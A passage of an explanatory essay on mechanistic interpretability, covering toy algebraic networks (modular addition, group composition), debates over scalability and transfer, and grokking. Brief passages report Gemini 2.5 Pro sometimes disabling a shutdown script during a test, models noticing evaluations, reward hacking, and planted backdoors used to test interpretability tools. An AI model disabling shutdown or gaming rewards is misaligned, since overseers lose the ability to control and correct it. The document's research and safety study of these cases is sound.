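Nanda spent roughly three weeks on a network of about 226,000 parameters. At the same rate per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 25,000 years. Nobody plans to work that way, but the calculation illustrates Casper's criticism that these researchers had chosen one of the least scalable methods available. He argued that the priority should be to automate the search for hypotheses, and that mechanistic interpretability could not scale otherwise.

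One reader thought requiring full automation was too strict, since human ideas are so useful, and proposed that human labour should instead grow much more slowly than the network, perhaps with the logarithm of its size. Three weeks of work on the small network would then become only about six weeks on the large one. By this standard, we would judge a toy analysis mainly by how much of the work someone would have to repeat on a network ten times the size.

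Algebraic tasks could help test automated methods, because researchers already have good hypotheses to compare the output against, but other tasks have known answers too. Casper and his colleagues planted backdoors in networks and checked whether interpretability tools could identify the triggers. They knew exactly what each trigger was, and finding a trigger is much closer to a safety auditor's job than finding a Fourier feature.

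Casper wanted to judge interpretability tools by whether they help people do something useful, such as predicting a system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, controlling it by changing its weights, or replacing a system that performs a non-trivial task with a simpler program. In 2023, mechanistic interpretability had produced few results of this kind. Casper told AXRP that he had listed 21 or 22 papers whose methods seemed competitive for diagnosing or debugging models, and that most came from outside the usual AI safety interpretability community. He acknowledged that the list was subjective and incomplete.

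The analysis of modular addition comes close to passing the replacement test, because the network performs better when only the five main frequencies are kept in its scores. Although the explanation is good, the work falls short of Casper's standard because the task is trivial and nobody needs a replacement for a network that adds modulo 113.

A reader objected that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed, but thought the toy problems in interpretability were easier in kind. He compared them to a project to automate programming in which people write simple algorithms by hand, producing correct programs but making no progress on automation. He also said that toy work ought to lead to competitive engineering eventually, and that he saw no clear trend toward this after about six years of research on circuits.

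The comparison with science is good if toy networks and large models obey the same laws. Physicists could learn about larger atoms from hydrogen because the same equations apply to both. A small transformer and a language model have similar parts and learn by similar methods, so findings about training might carry over. We would need a further reason to expect a finding about the algorithm for modular addition to carry over, because the two networks have learned very different things.

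Casper wrote that researchers absolutely need to experiment with toy models and new concepts, as engineers do all the time. But he objected to the large share of effort that exploratory work received, and asked researchers to say plainly when their work was exploratory and how it could lead to something practical. He told AXRP that applied work shows sooner whether the field is getting anywhere, which is especially important if powerful AI may arrive soon.

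### Distance from frontier models

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position. Nanda, who reverse-engineered modular addition, co-wrote the team's statement and now recommends that most people in the field do a different kind of research.

The team advises researchers with no fixed goal to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising from several points of view, often because it resembles future systems in some important way. Toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small don't qualify, because they are so artificial and so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team allows that projects on toy models can be great, but it wants them to have an especially convincing link to a real safety goal and an especially convincing proxy task, meaning a measurable task on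 today's models whose solution would be evidence of progress towards that goal.

Part of the reason is the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activations into a small number of meaningful parts. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured how accurately they reconstructed the activations for a given number of active parts. The scores improved, but the team later felt it had learned little from this about what the method was good for. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from these parts to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not.

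Research on algebraic tasks has a similar weakness when it measures success by the share of a network's scores that a formula explains. That share can rise without anyone knowing whether the work will help with a language model. However, most of the team's disappointments with sparse autoencoders came from work on language models, so researchers can choose a poor measure of progress in a realistic setting too. These disappointments are a better argument for practical tests than for avoiding toy models.

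Rapid progress in AI has also given researchers more natural examples of worrying behaviour to study. Researchers had long speculated that models might notice when they were being tested, but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025. By late 2025, they could study it in a frontier model and had to deal with it in a safety audit. Artificial settings were more attractive in 2023 because there were fewer natural examples.

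Such behaviour sometimes has a simple explanation. Google DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown had priority, the model always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods if necessary, but changing the prompt was enough to explain the behaviour.

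A toy project could still meet the team's standard. The team thinks that research on models far from future systems matters mostly because it shows which methods work. A researcher might develop a method on group composition, then compare it with simpler methods on a language model. A successful prediction can also count as a proxy task if what it helps explain matters for safety. If a researcher learned from modular addition how a certain kind of circuit might form, they could predict when one would appear in a language model and check. Nanda had earlier called it a crucial mistake to build elegant theories on toy models and never check them on the models people care about.

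The team also recommends a time limit, ideally about two weeks, for finding out whether an exploratory project is promising. Nanda's analysis of modular addition would nearly have fitted within that limit. The new approach would also have required showing, soon afterwards, that the result was useful for something else.

The team cannot rule out that more ambitious reverse engineering would succeed with time and investment, and does not want that work to stop. Its members disagree about how much effort should go to basic science, but agree that some of the field should pursue it. They suspect that there is too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it, but find this hard to measure. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to look something like today's language models. If those systems are very different, they say, a more fundamental science of deep learning might be a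 better choice, although it would still be hard to tell which findings would transfer.

### Whether large networks have short explanations

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott make a more sweeping objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large AI model is a complex system, with a huge number of components that interact weakly and nonlinearly. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level than their individual components. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists seldom explain a decision neuron by neuron.

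The argument is mainly about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, which would make it at least a billion times shorter than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if so short a description were enough, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Researchers can summarise the model's main features, but a summary leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

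The article also lists techniques that attracted excitement and then disappointed. In one example, researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performed a single task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons. They want less money and attention to go to mechanistic research, but don't ask everyone to stop doing it.

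This is an argument against reverse engineering in general. The article mentions small models only in a remark that results on them may not scale, and it doesn't discuss algebraic tasks. The modular addition network is what we would expect if the argument were right. A short formula describes it because its task has a short description, and the network was much larger than it needed to be.

The modular addition network has no unusual cases that a summary would leave out, and it performs better with only its main frequencies. Google DeepMind's team suspects that large models, by contrast, have some readable structure that accounts for their main behaviour, along with many messier rules of thumb that also improve their performance. Toy networks like this one therefore offer little practice with the part of a large model that is hardest to explain.

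The complexity argument is less convincing as a proof that nobody can understand a large model, since people may still answer particular questions about a system too large to hold in mind. The argument is also compatible with toy research that looks for general facts about training rather than a complete description of a large model. Someone who accepts it should expect less from attempts to scale up the modular addition analysis, but could still value a finding about grokking.

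### When searching under the streetlight is rational

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be, like the man in an old joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Some critics think it affects far more than toy models. In one online discussion, a critic argued that today's language models are not minds and that studying them also avoids the hard part of alignment. The other participant replied that no topic is easy to study until someone does the work to make it so. Early work on easy problems can provide the tools for harder ones, but the critic wanted people to distinguish work that addresses the hard problem now from work that might do so later.

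The man in the joke isn't necessarily being foolish. If he might have dropped his keys under the light, a quick look there could be worthwhile before a long search in the dark. When the prize is the same in both places, he should begin with the place that has the highest value of

(chance that the answer is there × chance of finding it if it is there) ÷ cost of the search.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. For toy networks, "the chance that the answer is there" means the chance that what researchers learn from them will transfer.

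| Place to search | Chance the answer is there | Chance of finding it if there | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy networks | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Frontier models | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Toy networks, if transfer is less likely | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.008 |

Given the numbers in the first two rows, researchers should start with toy networks, even though the answer is nine times as likely to be in frontier models. Starting with toy networks takes 1 unit of effort, plus another 5 in the 92% of cases where the search fails, for an average of 5.6. Starting with frontier models takes about 5.96. If the chance of transfer falls from 10% to 1%, frontier models become the better place to start. The two starting points are equally good when that chance is just over 1.1%.

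Critics and defenders of algebraic tasks therefore disagree mainly about how likely the findings are to transfer. Both can agree that small networks take few resources to study and that researchers can often explain them. Casper thinks this success is weak evidence about harder networks because the hypotheses are too easy to find, and Google DeepMind's team worries about quirks. People who expect general laws of learning to hold in networks of every size will consider transfer more likely.

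Other changes could also put frontier models first. If the chance of finding the answer in them rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the value of studying them would rise to 0.09, slightly above that of studying toy networks. Google DeepMind's case rests partly on the belief that work on real models has become more productive. A general lesson about circuits might also be worth less to an auditor than direct evidence of deception in the model under review. If it were worth only a tenth as much, frontier models would again come first.

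Each failed search of toy networks also makes it less likely that the answer is there. Suppose each new search independently has an 80% chance of finding the answer if it is there. After one failure, the value of searching toy networks again falls from 0.08 to about 0.017, still higher than the value for frontier models. After two failures it falls to about 0.004, and researchers should move on. Casper's complaint about six years without a clear trend towards useful tools is an argument of this kind. Its weight depends on whether those years were a fair test, since a finding about a toy network can look like a failure until somebody tries it on a larger one.

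## Whether even the small networks have been explained correctly

Researchers have disagreed about how some small networks work, even though critics and defenders of algebraic tasks mostly agree that such networks can be explained with enough effort. Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams studied group composition in networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects, and reached three different conclusions about how the networks do it. Researchers have also disagreed about modular addition, where Casper had seen little room for doubt.

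### Matrices or cosets

The six permutations of three objects are enough to illustrate the disagreement. They correspond to the six ways of moving an equilateral triangle onto itself: leaving it alone, rotating it by a third of a turn in either direction, or flipping it over one of three axes. Suppose the corners are numbered 1, 2 and 3, a swaps corners 1 and 2, b swaps corners 2 and 3, and the task is to find ab, which means doing b first and then a. Together the two swaps send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so ab is a rotation.

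Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks find such products by multiplying matrices. This group has three irreducible representations. One assigns the number 1 to every permutation and is no help. Another, the sign, assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations and −1 to the three swaps. The third assigns to each permutation the two-by-two matrix that moves the triangle accordingly. With corner 1 at (1, 0), corner 2 at (−0.5, 0.87) and corner 3 at (−0.5, −0.87), the matrices have these rows:

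- a: (−0.5, 0.87) and (0.87, 0.5)
- b: (1, 0) and (0, −1)
- ab: (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5)

The last matrix is the product of the first two, and it rotates the plane by a third of a turn. Scoring by the trace, as in the general algorithm, gives the right candidate a score of 2, the identity and the other rotation −1 each, and the swaps 0.

The evidence for this account came mainly from a network with 128 neurons that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues found that 119 neurons used a representation of four-by-four matrices, seven used the sign, and two were never active. They could read the four-by-four matrix of the product ab off the neurons almost exactly. Removing the directions that encode it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by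 70%.

However, Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the middle step, how the neurons multiply four-by-four matrices. They worked out the multiplication only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. In the neurons that used the larger matrices, only about 11% of the variation tracked the product ab, and most of the rest tracked a or b alone.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained the same kind of network 128 times on permutations of five objects and 100 times on permutations of six. It found that the contribution of each of the two permutations to a neuron's input usually takes only a few distinct values. These values correspond to cosets. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element gives a coset. For the triangle, the two permutations that leave corner 1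 in place form a subgroup. Its cosets sort the six permutations into three pairs by where they send corner 1 or, if the fixed element multiplies from the other side, by which corner they send to position 1.

A network can also use cosets to find a product. Take the question of whether ab sends corner 1 to position 2. If b sends corner 1 to position i, and a moves the corner at position j to position 2, the answer is yes exactly when i = j. A neuron can check this by addition. Let b contribute 2, 0 or −2 when i is 1, 2 or 3, and let a contribute −2, 0 or 2 when j is 1, 2 or 3. The contributions cancel exactly when i = j. If their sum is positive, the neuron becomes active and lowers the score of every candidate that sends corner 1 to position 2. A second neuron with the signs reversed handles negative sums. There are nine such questions, one for each pair of corner and position, and only the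 right answer loses no points on any of them.

If each ruled-out placement costs a candidate one point, the two methods give these scores:

| Candidate | Sends 1, 2, 3 to | Score from matrices | Score from cosets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1, 2, 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Rotation (correct) | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other rotation | 3, 1, 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | −2 |
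| Swap 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 0 | −2 |

The scores in the two columns always differ by 2, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change a network's probabilities, so nobody could tell from these outputs which method produced them. Stander and colleagues made the same point about the larger networks, arguing that the scores correlate with matrix traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that the true product and the candidate share.

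They also tested their account by changing the networks' internals. Removing the neurons that did not follow any subgroup's cosets did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm, as they expected if the networks depend on cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could replace a pair, lowered the loss. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices.

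Stander and colleagues set out to build on the earlier paper by Chughtai and others but ended up contradicting it. They concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### Proving that an explanation is good enough

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account left out the bias terms in the output, and it allowed many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

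Wu and colleagues' account is easy to picture on the triangle. Three arrows run from the centre to the corners, and each two-by-two matrix moves these arrows onto one another. An arrow's height is its extent along a fixed direction in the plane. Each neuron has a pair of corners, P and Q, and compares the height of P's arrow after undoing a with the height of Q's arrow after applying b. If ab sends Q to P, these are the same arrow and the heights cancel.

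Both earlier observations follow from this. A height depends only on where a corner goes, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of matrix entries, so it belongs to a single irreducible representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they have both properties.

It also explains why the right answer wins. Its formula for the triangle implies that a candidate c loses points whenever undoing a after c would leave a corner higher than b leaves it. For the right candidate, the two heights match at every corner, so it loses no points. A wrong candidate puts the same three heights in a different order, so if the heights are distinct, at least one corner ends up too high. This works only if all the neurons measure height along the same direction and every pair of corners has a neuron.

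Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program instead of relying on ablations. In four steps, the program reads a network's weights and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next-highest in the idealised network. One run is enough for the new account, because the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the true product.
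3. It calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

Permutations of five objects give 120 × 120 = 14,400 input pairs, so a computer can also find the exact accuracy by trying them all. The explanation is useful because it gives a good bound with less computation. ARC later set a similar standard for AlgZoo, but it wants an estimate of accuracy rather than a guaranteed minimum.

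Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them and a bound of 0% for about half. Computing the bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The coset explanation alone gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks.

The networks with poor bounds were still accurate, since testing every input pair gave an average accuracy of 100%. Wu and colleagues inspected them and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs were missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The explanation therefore held for roughly half of the networks, even though all of them had the same architecture and had learned the same task.

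A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because the proof is valid however the explanation was found. A bound of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the fault may lie in how someone translated the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they translated the coset account. The zeros show that this account wasn't complete enough for their proof, but it could still be right about what individual neurons do.

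They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the effects were in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results Stander and colleagues got were not good evidence for it.

A later theoretical result gives the new account some support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a related network with squaring neurons is trained on the complete table, each neuron converges to one irreducible representation and its input and output weights align much as Wu and colleagues had observed.

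### Clock and pizza

The algorithm Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is often called the "clock" because it adds angles around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks use a different method. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which could not multiply information about one input by information about the other.

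Both kinds of network placed the numbers on circles. In the network with constant attention, however, the next step seemed to be averaging the two points, which gives the midpoint between them. With w = 2πk/p as before, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The size of the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative sign puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, 1 + 3 makes 4, and so do 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 after subtracting 12. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards the 2, and the midpoint of the third lies on the same line but towards the 8. The network has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The regions around the lines look like slices, so Zhong and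 colleagues called the method the "pizza".

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With a prime such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

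The two methods predict different scores for a candidate c:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a+b−c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

In the pizza formula, a right answer gets a lower score when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention but not in the one with ordinary attention. After they isolated a single circle in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also compared how small changes to the vectors for a and b affect the score. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so the effects should be the same, while multiplication generally makes them different. The effects were 99% similar in the first network and 33% similar in the second.

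A formula for the wrong algorithm can explain 75% of the variation in a network's behaviour if that algorithm shares most of its structure with the right one. This is a reason to worry about judging explanations by the share of variation they account for.

Zhong and colleagues had described what the layer of neurons computes, but not fully how it does so. Yip and colleagues (2024), whose result Wu and colleagues summarise, found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, both shifted by the same angle φ, and applies ReLU. Its output weight for c is a wave shifted by 2φ. If the shifts are spread around the circle, the sum over all neurons is close to

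∫ cos(wc + 2φ) × ReLU[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] dφ,

which is a fixed multiple of the pizza formula. The two waves inside the brackets combine into a single wave, 2cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ). ReLU of a quantity is half the quantity plus half its absolute value. The first half cancels out in the integral. The absolute value repeats twice as often as the original wave, and this doubles the angle from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). Many simple neurons together thus carry out a step that earlier work had left as a black box, and Yip and colleagues could use this to bound a network's error.

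McCracken and colleagues (2025) then questioned whether the clock and the pizza are really different, and proposed a common algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. A network that works modulo a prime has no smaller remainders to use, but each frequency gives approximate information about the answer, and a few frequencies together leave one candidate. According to the abstract of a Fields Institute talk on this research, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, the circuits all implement this algorithm despite their seemingly conflicting descriptions.

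In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (December 2025) grouped all the neurons with the same frequency and studied the shape that the neurons' inputs form as a and b vary. The shape should be a circle if the network adds angles before this point, as in the clock, and a filled disc if it adds the points themselves, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. In the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, they found a disc in the supposed clock as well as in the pizza. The two kinds of transformer also had very similar patterns of neuron activity across hundreds of new networks. They concluded that the clock does not occur naturally.

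The disc in the published clock network is good evidence against the original description of it. The claim that the two kinds of network do the same thing is less secure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found a very strong difference in how symmetrically the two kinds respond to changes in a and b. They also report that with ordinary attention, some neurons receive an extra term that depends on the sum a + b, and that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. Networks with ordinary attention may therefore work mostly like the pizza, with a little of the clock added. The new networks were trained on 90% of the input pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30%, so it would be worth repeating the analysis on the original network before ruling out the clock there.

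### Universality

Whether clock and pizza differ bears on universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which networks trained in similar ways all develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow common principles but may each apply them differently.

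Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four random starting points each, and found that the matrix account fitted all of them. But when they trained 50 networks on permutations of five objects, changing only the random starting point, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong version. They still hoped for something like a periodic table of all the features networks could use for a task, even if nobody could predict which ones a particular network would use.

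Some of the apparent randomness may come from an incomplete explanation. Two of the representations for five objects use four-by-four matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues expected them to be about equally common, but the networks learned one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues noted that the common one can work with five arrows, while the rare one needs at least ten. Their mechanism requires a neuron for each pair, so the first needs 25 neurons and the second 100. Ranking all the representations from fewest neurons to most gives the same order as ranking them from most to least common in Chughtai and colleagues' results. This explanation came after the results, but researchers could test it on other groups.

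Zhong and colleagues made universality look less likely, because a small change to attention seemed to produce a different algorithm. They also found networks that didn't use circles at all. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues believe their results make universality plausible again, at least for the architectures they studied, if networks that learn simplified versions of the same shape count as similar.

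Transfer depends heavily on what counts as similar. A researcher who looks for circles in a language model might find them whether the model uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, but one who looks for a neuron that multiplies a sine by a cosine could miss the pizza algorithm. If only weak universality holds, toy networks can supply a list of mechanisms to look for, but an auditor would have to check which of them a given model uses. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also worry that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for the same task, a large language model might contain several of them at once. Finding one circuit would then not fully explain how the model performs the task.

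Even if all networks trained only on group tasks learned the same algorithm, language models might not use it, but finding different algorithms among the small networks would be a bad sign for transfer. If changing the attention in a small transformer is enough to change its algorithm, there is little reason to expect the same algorithm in a language model, which differs from it in many more ways.

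### Do the corrections justify the investment?

The usual lesson from these disputes is that an explanation can pass ablation tests and still be wrong or incomplete, and that researchers noticed this because they were working in a setting where the truth was known. The first claim holds up well. An ablation shows that a network needs something, but not how the network uses it. Removing the directions that encode the matrix of ab also removes information about which cosets ab belongs to, since both descriptions refer to the same part of the network, so both accounts predict the damage.

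The second half is only partly right. Researchers knew the right answer to every input, and mathematicians had already listed the subgroups and representations, but nobody knew which algorithm the networks used, because training had produced it. The corrections came from new teams who studied the same problem. Stander and colleagues could search all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects for the best match to each neuron, and Wu and colleagues discovered gaps in their own understanding when they failed to get good bounds. To test interpretability methods more directly, researchers would need networks with a known algorithm deliberately built in.

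Researchers who study language models have far fewer ways to catch such mistakes, which is the best argument for investing in algebraic tasks. These tasks let researchers compare different tests of an explanation, which is how Wu and colleagues learned that the interventions gave only weak support. Wu and colleagues also guessed an important relation between their networks' weights by analogy with Yip and colleagues' work on modular addition, another toy task. Funding and training aimed at AI safety helped produce these results. Chughtai and some of Wu's team did their research in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy gave grants to members of Wu's team.

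But researchers did not need algebraic tasks to learn that interpretability methods can mislead. Stander and colleagues cite many earlier warnings, including several from work on language models. The algebraic tasks added a method for getting from such a warning to a better explanation. So far, that method is hard to use elsewhere. The proofs saved about two thirds of the computing time on networks with 14,400 possible inputs, but they required an almost complete description of the network, which nobody has for a language model.

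Because even these networks are hard to explain, they are also less promising to search, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose that in the earlier streetlight example, the chance of finding an answer, if one is there, falls from 80% to 45%, the share of networks for which Wu and colleagues obtained a bound of at least 95%. The value of searching toy networks would then fall from 0.08 to 0.045, still five times the value of searching frontier models.

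The disputes should have a larger effect on confidence in explanations of large models. By 2023, the coset account had passed ablations and several targeted interventions on 128 networks, where every possible input could be checked, but it still left out how the neurons fit together. An explanation of a language model that has passed only ablations on a sample of text deserves less confidence than the coset account did.

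## What grokking teaches about how circuits form

An explanation of a finished network can also help researchers study how training produced it. If the ability that appears late in grokking builds up inside the network first, an internal measurement could reveal it before behavioural tests do. Some researchers hope that developers could detect dangerous abilities in large models early in the same way. Nanda and colleagues mention reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They cite an earlier study in which reward hacking could appear after making a model as little as 30% larger.

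### Measuring a circuit before it shows in behaviour

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly, starting before a sudden change in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues built two for modular addition, using the five frequencies they had found in their main network.

Both start from the network's scores for every candidate answer on each of the 12,769 input pairs. For each candidate answer, a Fourier transform rewrites the scores as a sum of waves in a and b.

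- **Restricted loss.** Keep the constant term and the 20 waves that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five frequencies, set everything else to zero, and compute the loss from what remains. If the result is low, the Fourier algorithm alone is good enough to do the task.
- **Excluded loss.** Remove only the five frequencies, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over many waves, so this does little harm to a network that has memorised its examples. It does a lot of harm to one that relies on the Fourier algorithm.

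Nanda and colleagues computed both measures throughout the main training run and found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Circuit formation lasted 8,000 epochs, longer than the other two phases together. Loss stayed flat on both training and unseen pairs, so even this finer measure of behaviour than accuracy gave no warning. But excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was coming to rely on the Fourier algorithm even for pairs it had already memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped during cleanup, after the circuit had formed. The sum of the squared weights fell sharply then, and Nanda and colleagues concluded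 that weight decay was removing the memorised solution, which the network no longer needed.

This is good evidence of a hidden build-up in this network, but nobody could have used it as a warning at the time. Both measures require the five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. A network with a different random starting point uses other frequencies, so the same measures would miss its progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says that researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. It calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

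Later measures need less advance knowledge. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks how far each neuron concentrates on a single frequency, whichever one that turns out to be. If v₁, v₂, … are the Fourier coefficients of a neuron's weights, the measure is

(v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + …) ÷ (v₁² + v₂² + …)².

It equals 1 when only one coefficient is non-zero and 1/22 when 22 coefficients are equally large. A researcher can compute it from the first step of a new training run without knowing which frequencies will win. But the researcher has to know to look at frequencies, and someone learned that by reverse-engineering an earlier network.

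Developers could try something similar with language models by reverse-engineering an ability in one model and looking for the same circuit while training its successor. This would work only if the successor learned the ability in a recognisable form, so it depends on the unresolved question of universality. It would also give no warning of an ability that no earlier model had.

### Why the general solution wins

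The three phases describe what happened but don't explain why a network that already answers every training example correctly should change its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the general method gets more out of the same weights. Training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α is the strength of weight decay. The prediction loss keeps rewarding higher scores for the right answer even after accuracy reaches 100%, because higher scores make the network more confident. Weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

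Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, and let training adjust their strengths. The usual delay before generalisation appeared. When they made the general table less efficient, the loss on unseen examples never fell, and when both tables could grow equally fast, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that they cause it in a real network.

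On this account, the amount of training data determines which circuit needs less weight. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, while a general circuit already handles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorisation needs 0.5 units of squared weight per example, and the general circuit needs 800 units regardless of the number of examples. Memorisation then needs less than the general circuit for 1,000 examples (500 units) and more for 4,000 (2,000 units), and the two are equal at 1,600. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so this critical size stays the same.

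Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this reasoning and tested them on addition modulo 113.

The first experiment compared the two kinds of circuit. Networks trained on random labels could only memorise, because such labels leave nothing general to learn. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores. Networks that had learned the Fourier algorithm did not, although their efficiency varied considerably with the random starting point.

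Two further predictions concerned "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising. This should happen when training continues on a subset below the critical size, because memorisation then becomes more efficient, and the critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the pairs and then continuing on smaller subsets. Below a threshold size, accuracy on the removed pairs dropped to almost zero. The threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, and they reproduced the effect on other tasks. Researchers already knew that networks can forget old knowledge when they train on new examples, but these networks forgot when they trained on fewer of the old ones.

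The last prediction was "semi-grokking", a late improvement that stops partway because the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues ran 200 training runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12% to 16% of all pairs. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end, including one that settled at 83% accuracy. This is the weakest of the four results, because the theory allowed semi-grokking without requiring it, and Varma and colleagues guessed that many of the partial cases would have grokked fully with more training. Ungrokking is much better evidence, because the theory predicted both a surprising reversal and what would not affect its threshold.

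The account is still incomplete. Grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in the most striking run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency to favour efficient circuits, but they did not demonstrate one. Their theory is also better at predicting which solution a network will settle on than when it will do so, because it does not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn or why the delay grows so rapidly as the dataset shrinks.

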